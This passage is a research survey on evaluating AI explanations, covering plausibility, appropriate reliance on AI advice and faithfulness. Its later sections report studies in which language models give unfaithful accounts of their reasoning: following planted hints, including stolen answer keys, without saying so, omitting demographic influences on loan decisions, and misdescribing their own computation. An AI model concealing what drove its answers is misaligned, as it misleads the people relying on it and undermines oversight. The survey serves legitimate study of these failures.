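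Another reason is that more plausible explanations are a sign of better predictions. Some researchers use the quality of explanations as a stand-in for a system's performance. In a hypothetical example from Jin and colleagues, a model is right 90% of the time. A hospital picks the most plausible of several explanation methods, which leads doctors to accept the model's advice in 5% more cases. The choice of method doesn't change the predictions, so in 1,000 cases doctors accept 50 more pieces of advice, of which five are wrong. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a misleading explanation.

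The example is less damaging than it looks, because the other 45 pieces of advice are right. If the doctors alone would have got only 40 of the 50 cases right, the more plausible explanations have helped their patients. The definition of a misleading explanation is also quite broad. Jin and colleagues defend it with an analogy to deductive logic, in which a valid argument can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion. But good evidence often supports predictions that turn out false. Some people with a recent missed payment and few savings repay their loans, and an honest explanation of why a model predicted default would still be plausible.

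Jin and colleagues partly accept the next reason, that plausible explanations show a model has learned sensible features. Developers can train a model to rely on the features experts use, and its explanations will then become more plausible because the model has improved. But choosing a different explanation method produces the same rise in plausibility without improving the model.

The remaining reasons are supposed benefits: transparency, trust, understanding and better decisions. Jin and colleagues reply that faithfulness is the proper measure of transparency. They agree that a plausible explanation makes people more likely to trust a single prediction. But lasting trust in a system depends partly on being able to predict when it will fail, which is harder when explanations look equally good for right and wrong advice.

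More contentiously, Jin and colleagues deny that an explanation has to be plausible to be understood. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), by contrast, treats plausibility as a prerequisite for intelligibility, and intelligibility as a prerequisite for usefulness. In Jin and colleagues' example, a model tells bees from flies and highlights parts of the insect that a person wouldn't have picked. A caption describing the highlighted features makes the explanation easier to understand, even though they still don't match the person's choice. This is a good objection if plausibility means overlap with the features a person would pick. It is weaker if plausibility means convincingness, as it does for Jacovi and Goldberg, because the caption probably makes the explanation more convincing too.

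### Two theorems on human-AI teams

Two theorems concern the last supposed benefit, better decisions. Jin and colleagues ask when a person with AI advice can be more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone (complementary performance). Let h be the person's accuracy alone, m the AI's accuracy alone, and t the team's accuracy. Let R be the share of right advice that the person accepts, and W the share of wrong advice that they accept. When the person rejects the advice, they use their own answer.

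The person starts with accuracy h. Accepting right advice helps only where they would have been wrong, and accepting wrong advice hurts only where they would have been right. If their errors are unrelated to the AI's errors and to which advice they accept, then

t = h + m(1 − h)R − h(1 − m)W

The first theorem assumes that plausibility is independent of whether the AI is right. People who accept advice because its explanation is plausible will then accept the same share of right and wrong advice. If that share is a, the formula reduces to t = h + a(m − h), which is a weighted average of the two accuracies and can't exceed the higher one. The surgeon with 80% accuracy could reach at most 90%, by always following the model.

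The second theorem gives the conditions for doing better than both, on the assumption that greater plausibility never makes people less likely to accept advice:

- If the person is at least as accurate as the AI (h ≥ m), R must be greater than W × h(1 − m) / [m(1 − h)].
- If the AI is more accurate (m > h), R must be greater than that amount plus (m − h) / [m(1 − h)].

For the surgeon, the second condition is R > 0.44W + 0.56. To beat the model, she has to reject more than about 11% of the wrong advice if she accepts 95% of the right advice, and more than 45% if she accepts only 80%. Either way, she must on average find explanations of right advice more plausible than explanations of wrong advice.

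The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to people who decide whether to accept advice purely by how plausible the explanation is. Real experts often know which cases they find hard. Suppose the surgeon is always right about half of the scans, which she finds easy, and right 60% of the time about the rest. Her overall accuracy is still 80%. If the model is right 90% of the time on both kinds, and she follows it only on the hard scans, the team reaches 95% and so does better than the model alone, even if all the model's explanations are equally plausible.

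A large gain is also possible within the limit set by the first theorem. In a hospital where a surgeon has to make the decision, moving from 80% to 90% would matter a great deal to patients. Jin and colleagues object that a team that only matches the AI has gained nothing over letting the AI decide alone, but that isn't an option here. Their other objection, that persuading people with misleading explanations undermines their autonomy, is serious. Showing the surgeon her own track record and the AI's would be a simpler and more honest way to achieve the same gain.

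### What the tumour data show

Jin and colleagues support their argument with new analyses of two earlier studies. In one, 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 scans, with advice from a model and a heatmap of the regions important to its prediction. They rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their own clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model (649 decisions) and 3.82 when it didn't (95). After adjustment for scan difficulty, the neurosurgeons agreed with the model 94% of the time when they rated the heatmap above 5 and 77% of the time otherwise.

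Jin and colleagues interpret the 17-point difference as an effect of plausibility. Prior agreement with the model may explain some of it, because surgeons who already agreed with the model's grade would probably judge its heatmap more favourably. The surgeons recorded a first judgement before they saw the advice, so counting how often they changed it afterwards might have helped to settle this, but Jin and colleagues compared only the final decisions.

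The other analysis covers 16 explanation methods applied to five similar tumour-grading models with an average accuracy of 89%. Plausibility here is the share of highlighted features that lie inside the tumour area marked by humans. An explanation counts as misleading if its plausibility is more than 0.75 higher than the probability the model gave to the correct grade. Methods with higher average plausibility tended to produce misleading explanations more often, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean identical rankings).

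This evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of it follows from the definition of a misleading explanation. All 16 methods explained the same predictions, so one method could have more misleading explanations than another only by giving higher plausibility scores in cases where the model did badly. Nobody read the heatmaps in this analysis, so it can't show that they misled anyone. A model can also base its prediction on the tumour and still get the grade wrong, in which case a heatmap centred on the tumour accurately shows what the model used.

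### Plausibility as a means

*Unifying VXAI* keeps plausibility as a desirable property because explanations that fit people's expectations are easier to accept and interpret. A better reply to Jin and colleagues is that users often have little else to judge an explanation by. A surgeon can't inspect a neural network, but she can compare its heatmap with what she knows about tumours. If the heatmap highlights the edge of the scan, she has good reason to doubt the advice. This check is useful because nobody has tuned the heatmaps to look plausible to her.

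Jin and colleagues reject plausibility as a goal but accept it as an intermediate measure, which an evaluator can use to find out whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. The evaluator would compare the plausibility of explanations for right and wrong predictions. If a method's explanations average 0.7 for right predictions and 0.4 for wrong ones, users can treat low plausibility as a warning. They can't do this with a method that averages 0.9 for both, even though its explanations are more plausible.

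The evaluator should test faithfulness first. Gilpin and colleagues, cited in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), point out that an explanation may look unreasonable because the model's reasoning is poor or because the explanation method is faulty. The comparison also requires cases with known outcomes, so it can't include refused loans.

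## Trustworthiness: does the explanation lead to the right amount of reliance?

The note about the missed payment led the loan officer, who had the card company's letter, to overrule the model. The note would be a failure if we judged it by how many people it persuades to follow the model's advice.

People who put trustworthiness first think an explanation should help people tell good advice from bad, so more trust is an improvement only where people trusted good advice too little. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that AI systems now take on tasks hard enough that they make mistakes. A doctor who would have found a cancer without help may miss it because of wrong advice. Older research often concerned advisers with interests of their own, such as a financial adviser who earns a bonus on certain products and would like clients to accept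 every recommendation. A hospital that sets up a system to help its own doctors has no reason to want them to accept every recommendation.

### An attitude, a behaviour and a property

Schemmer and colleagues use a standard definition from automation research, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. You may distrust your bank adviser but still follow their advice because you think it is your best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation.

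Trustworthiness is a property of whatever the person trusts. Advice is trustworthy if it is likely to be right, and an explanation is trustworthy if it is likely to be true. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues also distinguish between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour.

Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) write in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that many studies of explainable AI assume that explanations increase trust, although an explanation can also reveal a good reason not to trust a prediction. They suggest measuring distrust separately instead of treating it as low trust. A loan officer could then score high on both, using the model often but checking its advice carefully. The idea is attractive, but they admit that few researchers have tested it.

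### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) argues that people trust an AI model to do something in particular, and calls this a contract. The contract might be that the model gives correct answers, protects privacy or doesn't discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk of being wrong.

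Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a loan officer trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models both cost money, so they tend to go together, and the officer may well be right that the model is good. But if the bank secretly swapped in a worse model and kept the interface, the officer would trust it just as much. The trust is therefore unwarranted even while the model is good. Distrust can be warranted or unwarranted in the same way.

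To apply this definition, researchers can measure people's trust in the model, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. A larger change in trust means that more of the original trust was warranted.

Explanations can help people form warranted trust even in a poor model. Suppose a bank's model judges 80% of salaried applicants correctly but only 20% of self-employed ones. If the bank gets equal numbers of each, the model is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation reveals the pattern, an officer can follow the advice for salaried applicants and ignore it for the others. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones.

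They distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from a good record in realistic tests. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user must understand how the model really reached its output, and that reasoning must match what the user thinks good reasoning looks like. Intrinsic trust therefore needs an explanation that is both faithful and plausible.

However, an explanation can lead to the right amount of reliance without being true. Imagine a system that invents its reasons but words them confidently when the model is probably right and hesitantly when it is probably wrong. An officer who reacts to the tone will follow mostly good advice. Their trust in the advice will be warranted, because it depends on how likely the model is to be right. But any trust they place in the explanation will be unwarranted, and they won't be able to give an applicant the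 true reason the bank refused her.

### Questionnaires, agreement and switching

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) lists three established ones: the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, the Trust in Automation questionnaire and the Trust Scale. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "I think I can trust the AI". Jacovi and colleagues warn that such questions measure nothing useful if the task is trivial and people lose nothing by following wrong advice.

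Even in a realistic task, a trust score doesn't show whether people trust the system too much or too little. Trust scores also correlate only weakly or moderately with reliance. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between trust scores and following advice, and Sun found one of 0.43.

Reliance is easier to observe. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice, while the switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Spillner and colleagues asked 298 people to predict which university students would drop out, and their final decisions matched the AI's advice 73% of the time. But participants who had to decide before seeing the advice switched in only 35% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Much of the agreement came from people and the AI reaching the same answer independently.

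An officer who always follows the model, right or wrong, gets a perfect score on both.

### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues therefore measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately. A person makes a decision, sees the advice and decides again. The researchers then calculate two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the right answer.
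- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person keeps the right answer.

Someone who can always tell good advice from bad scores 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first decision and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

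In a test of the ratios, 199 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. People who trusted the AI more had a higher first ratio and a lower second one. Both effects were small, but they are consistent with trust making people more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice may change their final decision. Schemmer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which deciding first reduced overreliance, but Spillner and colleagues found that it increased overreliance. Ratios measured this way may therefore be wrong for a loan officer who sees the advice as soon as they open the file.

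### The same explanation can help or harm

The two ratios alone aren't enough to tell whether an explanation improves decisions. Suppose a surgeon and a model each grade 100 tumours as low or high. They agree on 50. On another 30 the surgeon is wrong at first and the model is right, and on the last 20 the reverse is true. An explanation raises the first ratio from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the second from 0.7 to 0.4.

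The higher first ratio adds 9 right decisions (0.3 × 30), and the lower second ratio loses 6 (0.3 × 20), so the explanation helps. In a second hospital, with 20 cases of the first kind and 30 of the second, the same explanation adds 6 right decisions and loses 9.

| Right decisions in the 50 disagreements | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 20 | 30 |
| Model alone | 30 | 20 |
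| Surgeon with advice | 15 + 14 = 29 | 10 + 21 = 31 |
| Surgeon with advice and explanation | 24 + 8 = 32 | 16 + 12 = 28 |

The mix of cases depends on who is more accurate. In the first hospital, the model gets 10 more tumours right than the surgeon, so the surgeon does better by accepting more advice, even indiscriminately. In the second, the surgeon gets 10 more right than the model.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if a person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. By that standard, the explanation makes reliance appropriate in the first hospital. In the second, reliance was appropriate before the explanation was added, but the surgeon would now do better without the model.

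Explanations can raise one ratio and lower the other in practice too. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the first ratio compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered the second compared with no explanation.

The mix of right and wrong advice in an experiment may also be very different from the mix at work. Schemmer and colleagues' model judged about 86% of hotel reviews correctly, but they picked reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, which gave them enough cases to calculate both ratios. People working without the AI were right only about 55% of the time, so in ordinary use its advice could correct them far more often than it could mislead them. An explanation that made no difference to accuracy in the experiment could therefore be quite helpful at work.

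### Three views of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three views. Ten studies used what they call the traditional view, which applies the usual definition of appropriate reliance to people's final decisions and ignores their initial judgments. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. The other two used the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person is beneficial or detrimental.

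The views can lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Suppose a surgeon never looks at the model's advice and grades 80% of tumours correctly. On the traditional view, her reliance is appropriate 80% of the time, because with only two possible grades, every right decision either matches right advice or differs from wrong advice. Her ratios would be 0 and 1, which shows that the advice has no effect on her.

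Raees and Papangelis also review attempts to improve reliance, counting seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. Second opinions and designs that make people think before they accept advice were among the approaches with positive effects. Explanations based on examples or features had no clear effect, and neither did displays of the AI's uncertainty.

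These counts are only a rough guide, because they don't reflect effect sizes and the studies measured reliance in different ways. The negative group also includes task difficulty, which is an experimental condition, not a remedy. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Experienced loan officers might do better, since they have more knowledge to compare an explanation with.

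### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

Suppose the officer with the letter overrules the model and grants the loan, and the woman then loses her job and defaults. Because the model's advice to refuse turned out to be right, a measure based on outcomes counts the officer's decision as a failure to follow good advice, even though the officer had an excellent reason to reject it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this problem by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely the person and the AI are to be right in each kind of case. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which someone goes with the AI, and the appropriate level as that of the ideal decision-maker. They divide the gap between real and ideal performance into reliance loss, which comes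 from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose that 30 of the 50 disagreements at the first hospital concern blurred scans, and the model is right about 27 of them. The other 20 concern sharp scans, and the surgeon is right about 17. Always following the model gives 30 right decisions. Following it only on blurred scans gives 27 + 17 = 44, the best anyone could expect to do knowing only whether a scan was blurred. The surgeon would then follow the model in 30 of the 50 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 60%.

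To separate the two losses, we work out how well the surgeon could have done by following the model just as often as she did, but in the best cases:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which she follows the model | 21 (42%) | 36 (72%) |
| Right decisions | 29 | 32 |
| Best expected result at that reliance level | 36.8 | 39.8 |
| Reliance loss (44 minus the best result) | 7.2 | 4.2 |
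| Discrimination loss (the best result minus right decisions) | 7.8 | 7.8 |

With the explanation, the surgeon goes from relying on the model too little to relying on it too much. She makes three more right decisions because too much reliance (72%) is less harmful here than too little (42%), but she is no better at choosing when to follow the model. The hospital could have achieved the same benefit by telling her to follow it more often.

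The two losses need different remedies. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a US law school admission test with AI advice. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on the AI too much, but that this lowered their performance only slightly, and that most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation exaggerates what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, because it treats the answers in the data as known, but a stricter version supported the same conclusions. If this analysis is right, warning people to trust the AI less would have done little good.

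An overall score can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

### What an explanation could be worth

Decision theory can also show whether an explanation has any chance of helping. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) start from the result that an explanation computed from the details of a case and the model's prediction adds no information to them. An ideal decision-maker who has both, and knows how they relate to the outcome, gains nothing from the explanation. So explanations can help only because people don't make full use of the information they have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise allows for people who misread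 AI advice or give it too much or too little weight.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose measuring three things:

- The theoretic value is how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the details of each case than without them. If this is small, no explanation can help much.
- The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people don't already achieve with their own judgement.
- The behavioural value is how much decisions actually improve when people see the explanation.

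One example involves doctors deciding whether to order a biopsy. An estimate based on hospital records and chest X-rays is that making full use of the information would improve the result by about 25% over the best fixed policy, so an explanation has room to help. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) includes a measure, for single cases, of the useful information in an AI prediction that people leave unused.

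This approach lets a bank or hospital check the first two values before paying for an experiment with explanations. If loan officers already use nearly all the information in a file, a better explanation won't improve their decisions.

### The need for right answers

Most of these measures require someone to know which advice was right. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used them for tasks with fixed answers. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their method needs a true state that can be defined and some data in which that state is known. Such data can be hard to get. In their example, a doctor who decides against a biopsy doesn't find out whether the patient had the disease.

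The bank has the same problem with the applicants it refuses. It could test its officers on old loans, because it knows who repaid them, but it had approved all of those borrowers. Officers might rely on the model sensibly for applicants like these but badly for someone with 57 points.

One partial solution is to judge reliance by type of case. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance as relying on an AI where it is more accurate than humans. If a hospital finds, from a sample of scans with confirmed grades, that the model is more accurate than its surgeons on blurred scans, it can check whether they follow the model on new blurred scans before the laboratory results arrive. This method still requires correct answers for a sample of cases, but not for every decision.

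The experiment that Jacovi and colleagues suggest needs even fewer. The bank's engineers could scramble the income figures that reach the model for half of the test files. They wouldn't need to know who would have repaid to know that the advice on those files was worse. If officers with explanations follow the damaged advice less often than the normal advice, and officers without explanations don't, the explanations help people notice bad advice. But scrambled incomes may be much easier to notice than the mistakes a working model makes, so a good result would only show that officers can catch this kind of fault.

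Neither approach helps much with personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 2026).

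## Truthfulness: is the explanation accurate about the world and about the model?

Suppose the bank's system gives the loan officer a different note: *The applicant earns only $2,000 a month and has $1,000 in savings, so the system recommends refusal.* The figures are correct, and low income and savings are sensible reasons to hesitate. But they lowered her score by only 18 points, and the model would have approved her with the remaining 82. The refusal was caused by the missed payment, which never happened. The card company's letter is in the file, but the officer has no reason to think it matters and signs the refusal.

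Without an explanation, the officer would have had to read the file and might have asked whether the model had been given the letter. Some researchers put truth first because a false explanation can hide the model's mistake from the officer, who is there to catch it. The more relevant and convincing the explanation is, the better it hides the mistake, so it can be worse than no explanation.

Engineers can run into the same problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical self-driving car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign. If the car's written reasoning is "no obstacles ahead", the engineers will try to fix the wrong fault.

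### Human reasons are no answer key

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers must keep faithfulness separate from plausibility. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reasoned. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" here.

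They conclude that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks good, or by comparing it with reasons people have written. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Human-written reasons describe what the model should have used, so an invented explanation can match them perfectly.

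Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that even invented reasons can help users if those reasons look more convincing when the model is right than when it is wrong.

Appeal courts don't demand faithfulness from judges, and Barez and colleagues admit that they are asking more of models than we ask of people. They give three reasons for the difference. In critical fields, we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, but a model's accounts often aren't checked this way. Training can teach a model, even by accident, to leave its real reasons out of what it writes. Researchers are also allowed to inspect a model's internal activity, while we have no right to inspect a judge's thoughts.

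Researchers can measure both qualities separately. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a language model makes an edit to an input that is intended to reverse its own prediction. The edit counts as faithful if the prediction reverses. A separate score measures how much the edit overlaps with the evidence that people marked.

No explanation will be perfectly faithful, because anything simpler than the model must misdescribe it somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for which models and kinds of cases, instead of collecting counterexamples.

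### True of the film, false of the system

The two film recommendations from Maes and colleagues show why "broad truthfulness" needs both factuality and faithfulness. One recommends *The Bourne Identity* because it is "also in Paris", a mistake that anyone who has seen *Casino Royale* can spot. A truthful version would say that both are action-packed spy films with well-known actors.

The other explanation attributes the recommendation to the spy hero, although the system used only the fact that people who liked Bond films also liked this one. Knowledge of films alone would not reveal this error. A user who was tired of spies might ask for fewer spy films and find that the recommendations hardly changed.

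A company may prefer an unfaithful explanation because, as Maes and colleagues point out, describing a system as if it worked in another way can make it look more advanced or more respectful of privacy. They do, however, allow an explanation to leave out information that isn't essential.

In their account, an explanation misleads when it is both inaccurate and persuasive. To test for this, a researcher has to check whether the explanation is factually correct, check whether it reflects how the model reached its recommendation, and measure how much it changes the share of users who accept that recommendation. A falsehood too clumsy to convince anyone does not mislead, but language models seldom write clumsily. Maes and colleagues cite an online experiment by Danry and colleagues in which false explanations from a language model could persuade people more than honest ones.

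This definition, unlike the one Jin and colleagues use, excludes honest accounts of wrong predictions. But it is too narrow for decision support because it only covers people who accept the recommendation. The applicant who hears that $5,000 in savings will get her the loan has been misled about what to do next, even if she doesn't accept the refusal.

### Why a model's account of itself may be wrong

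Language models make the problem harder because the same system gives the answer and the explanation. Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey and colleagues traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the model did ordinary addition, while another part used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, and left out the lookup table.

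One cause of such errors is that a language model does many computations in parallel but writes one word at a time, so its explanation can follow only one of several routes to the answer. The routes may also be redundant. For example, a model might both retrieve from memory that the square root of 144 is 12 and calculate it, so deleting the calculation from its written reasoning would not change the answer.

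*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision.

Many researchers still assume that a model's written reasoning shows what it computes. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on this assumption, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

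### Testing whether models mention what influenced them

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is accurate about the model by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions it. In an early version by Turpin and colleagues, summarized by Barez and colleagues, the correct answer to every example question was in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used other tests and found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task.

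In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 open-weight models that write a reasoning trace before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. Whenever a model switched to that option, another language model judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

| Hint in favour of the wrong option | Switched answers | Trace acknowledged the hint |
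|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% |

The models' overall rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the difference. The models were more open about using a stolen answer than about deferring to a professor. This is a problem for a loan officer who types "I'm inclined to refuse" before asking for advice, because the model may agree and then give other reasons.

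These rates depend on the judging method, and a second method gave 82.6% for the same answers. Young also used blunter hints than earlier researchers did, which may have made the models more likely to mention them.

Users often see only the final answer, not the trace. In a rougher keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that trace and answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they know. That goes a little too far, since the instructions told the models to select one answer but didn't ask them to say what had influenced them. Still, a bank that shows its officers only the final answer can't assume that the answer includes the important parts of the trace.

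### Loans, hiring and admissions

Answering exam questions with hints is very different from assessing loans. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on loan applications, CVs and university applications. A language model suggested attributes that might affect the decision, then produced two versions of each application that differed in one attribute. The researchers looked for attributes that shifted decisions significantly but that the tested model cited as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

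Researchers found biases in all seven models they tested. In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a fatal problem in the first and as outweighed by other strengths in the second. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women, by between 1.5 and 2.8 points, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

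Most individual decisions were therefore unaffected, and the method can only find attributes that are selected for testing. It also counts an attribute as cited when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often dismissed demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail did affect the decision, the model would pass the test even though its false denial would be worse than not mentioning the detail.

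*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tries to use training to make models' explanations of their decisions more accurate. A model earns a reward for mentioning an added detail if and only if that detail changed its decision. This discourages explanations that cite factors that made no difference or omit factors that did. However, the reward covers only the details that the researchers add.

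### The case for the defence

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones, because any short account of a huge computation must leave things out. They had three small models explain the same answers many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned a professor's hint was close to 90%, which suggests that it could report the hint but usually didn't. For the other two, the chance stayed below 50%, and when the hint was in tags or formatting, extra attempts hardly raised it.

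They are right that leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning fake, and other tests of faithfulness often disagree with this one. But a hint that reverses the answer is not a minor detail, and the loan officer sees only one explanation, not 16.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide better evidence for the defence. They used the prediction test to measure how much explanations help an observer. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them real records about matters such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The cases in a pair differed in at most two features. The score is the share of wrong predictions that the explanations correct:

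(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is 10/30, or 33%. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. The observers were language models, though, and Hong and Roth found that explanations help language models much more than they help people.

Mayne and colleagues call between 5% and 15% of the explanations highly misleading, meaning that every observer who read them made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

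An explanation could also help observers just by giving a sensible reason for the answer, even if it reveals nothing about the model's own process. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the other models' explanations still scored 28% to 33%, roughly nine-tenths as much, so most of the benefit didn't require access to the model's process.

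### Predicting, justifying and explaining

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, gives a general argument for this kind of comparison. Wang is concerned with language models that explain *human* decisions, such as why somebody turned down a gamble. Three claims about such a model are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence:

- To show that the model predicts decisions, a researcher compares its predictions with choices it hasn't seen.
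- To show that it gives good rationales, the researcher can ask people whether its reasons are coherent and plausible.
- To show that it explains decisions, the researcher needs evidence that its reasons match what produced the choice.

A model could pass the first two tests by guessing the choice from statistical patterns and then adding a textbook reason, such as fear of losses. To test whether fear of losses explains the choice, a researcher could present the same gamble as a gain and as a loss and see whether people's choices change as the explanation implies. The researcher should also check that a system that only invents reasons for known choices fails this test.

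Wang notes that explaining a model's own computation accurately is a different goal from explaining a person's decision accurately. Still, the same reasoning applies to both. A bank may find that its model predicts defaults well and that its officers like the reasons the model gives, without knowing whether those reasons played any part in the loan refusals.

### Faithful but unusable

On the opposing view, a perfectly faithful explanation may be of no use to anyone. Researchers can reverse-engineer parts of a neural network, but a loan officer can't do much with a diagram of its circuits. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to non-experts. They also doubt that the standard tests of faithfulness work for language models, which can give different answers to the same question or change an answer because of a missing comma. They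 want researchers to also look at actionability, which is whether an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and act on them effectively.

They suggest several uses for self-explanations that don't depend on a model's ability to observe itself. A language model could put a technical explanation into words that suit the reader. It could give a doctor the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could argue for different positions so that a group considers more of them before deciding.

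Barez and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model copies a correct diagnosis from similar patients in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification is unfaithful, but it helps the doctor check the diagnosis. They worry that doctors will trust such a model too much and miss systematic errors in how it really works.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They ask for explanations that are both faithful and actionable, with a check on anything a language model rewrites. The GPT-4 story in which a tenant became a homeowner shows why that check is needed. Their opinion paper has no experiment to show that actionable explanations improve decisions, though it proposes some.

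The objection is strongest against *complete* accounts, which few people demand. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies the important causes and correctly describes how they led to the decision. The note that the missed payment subtracted 25 points does this in a sentence, and the officer could act on it.

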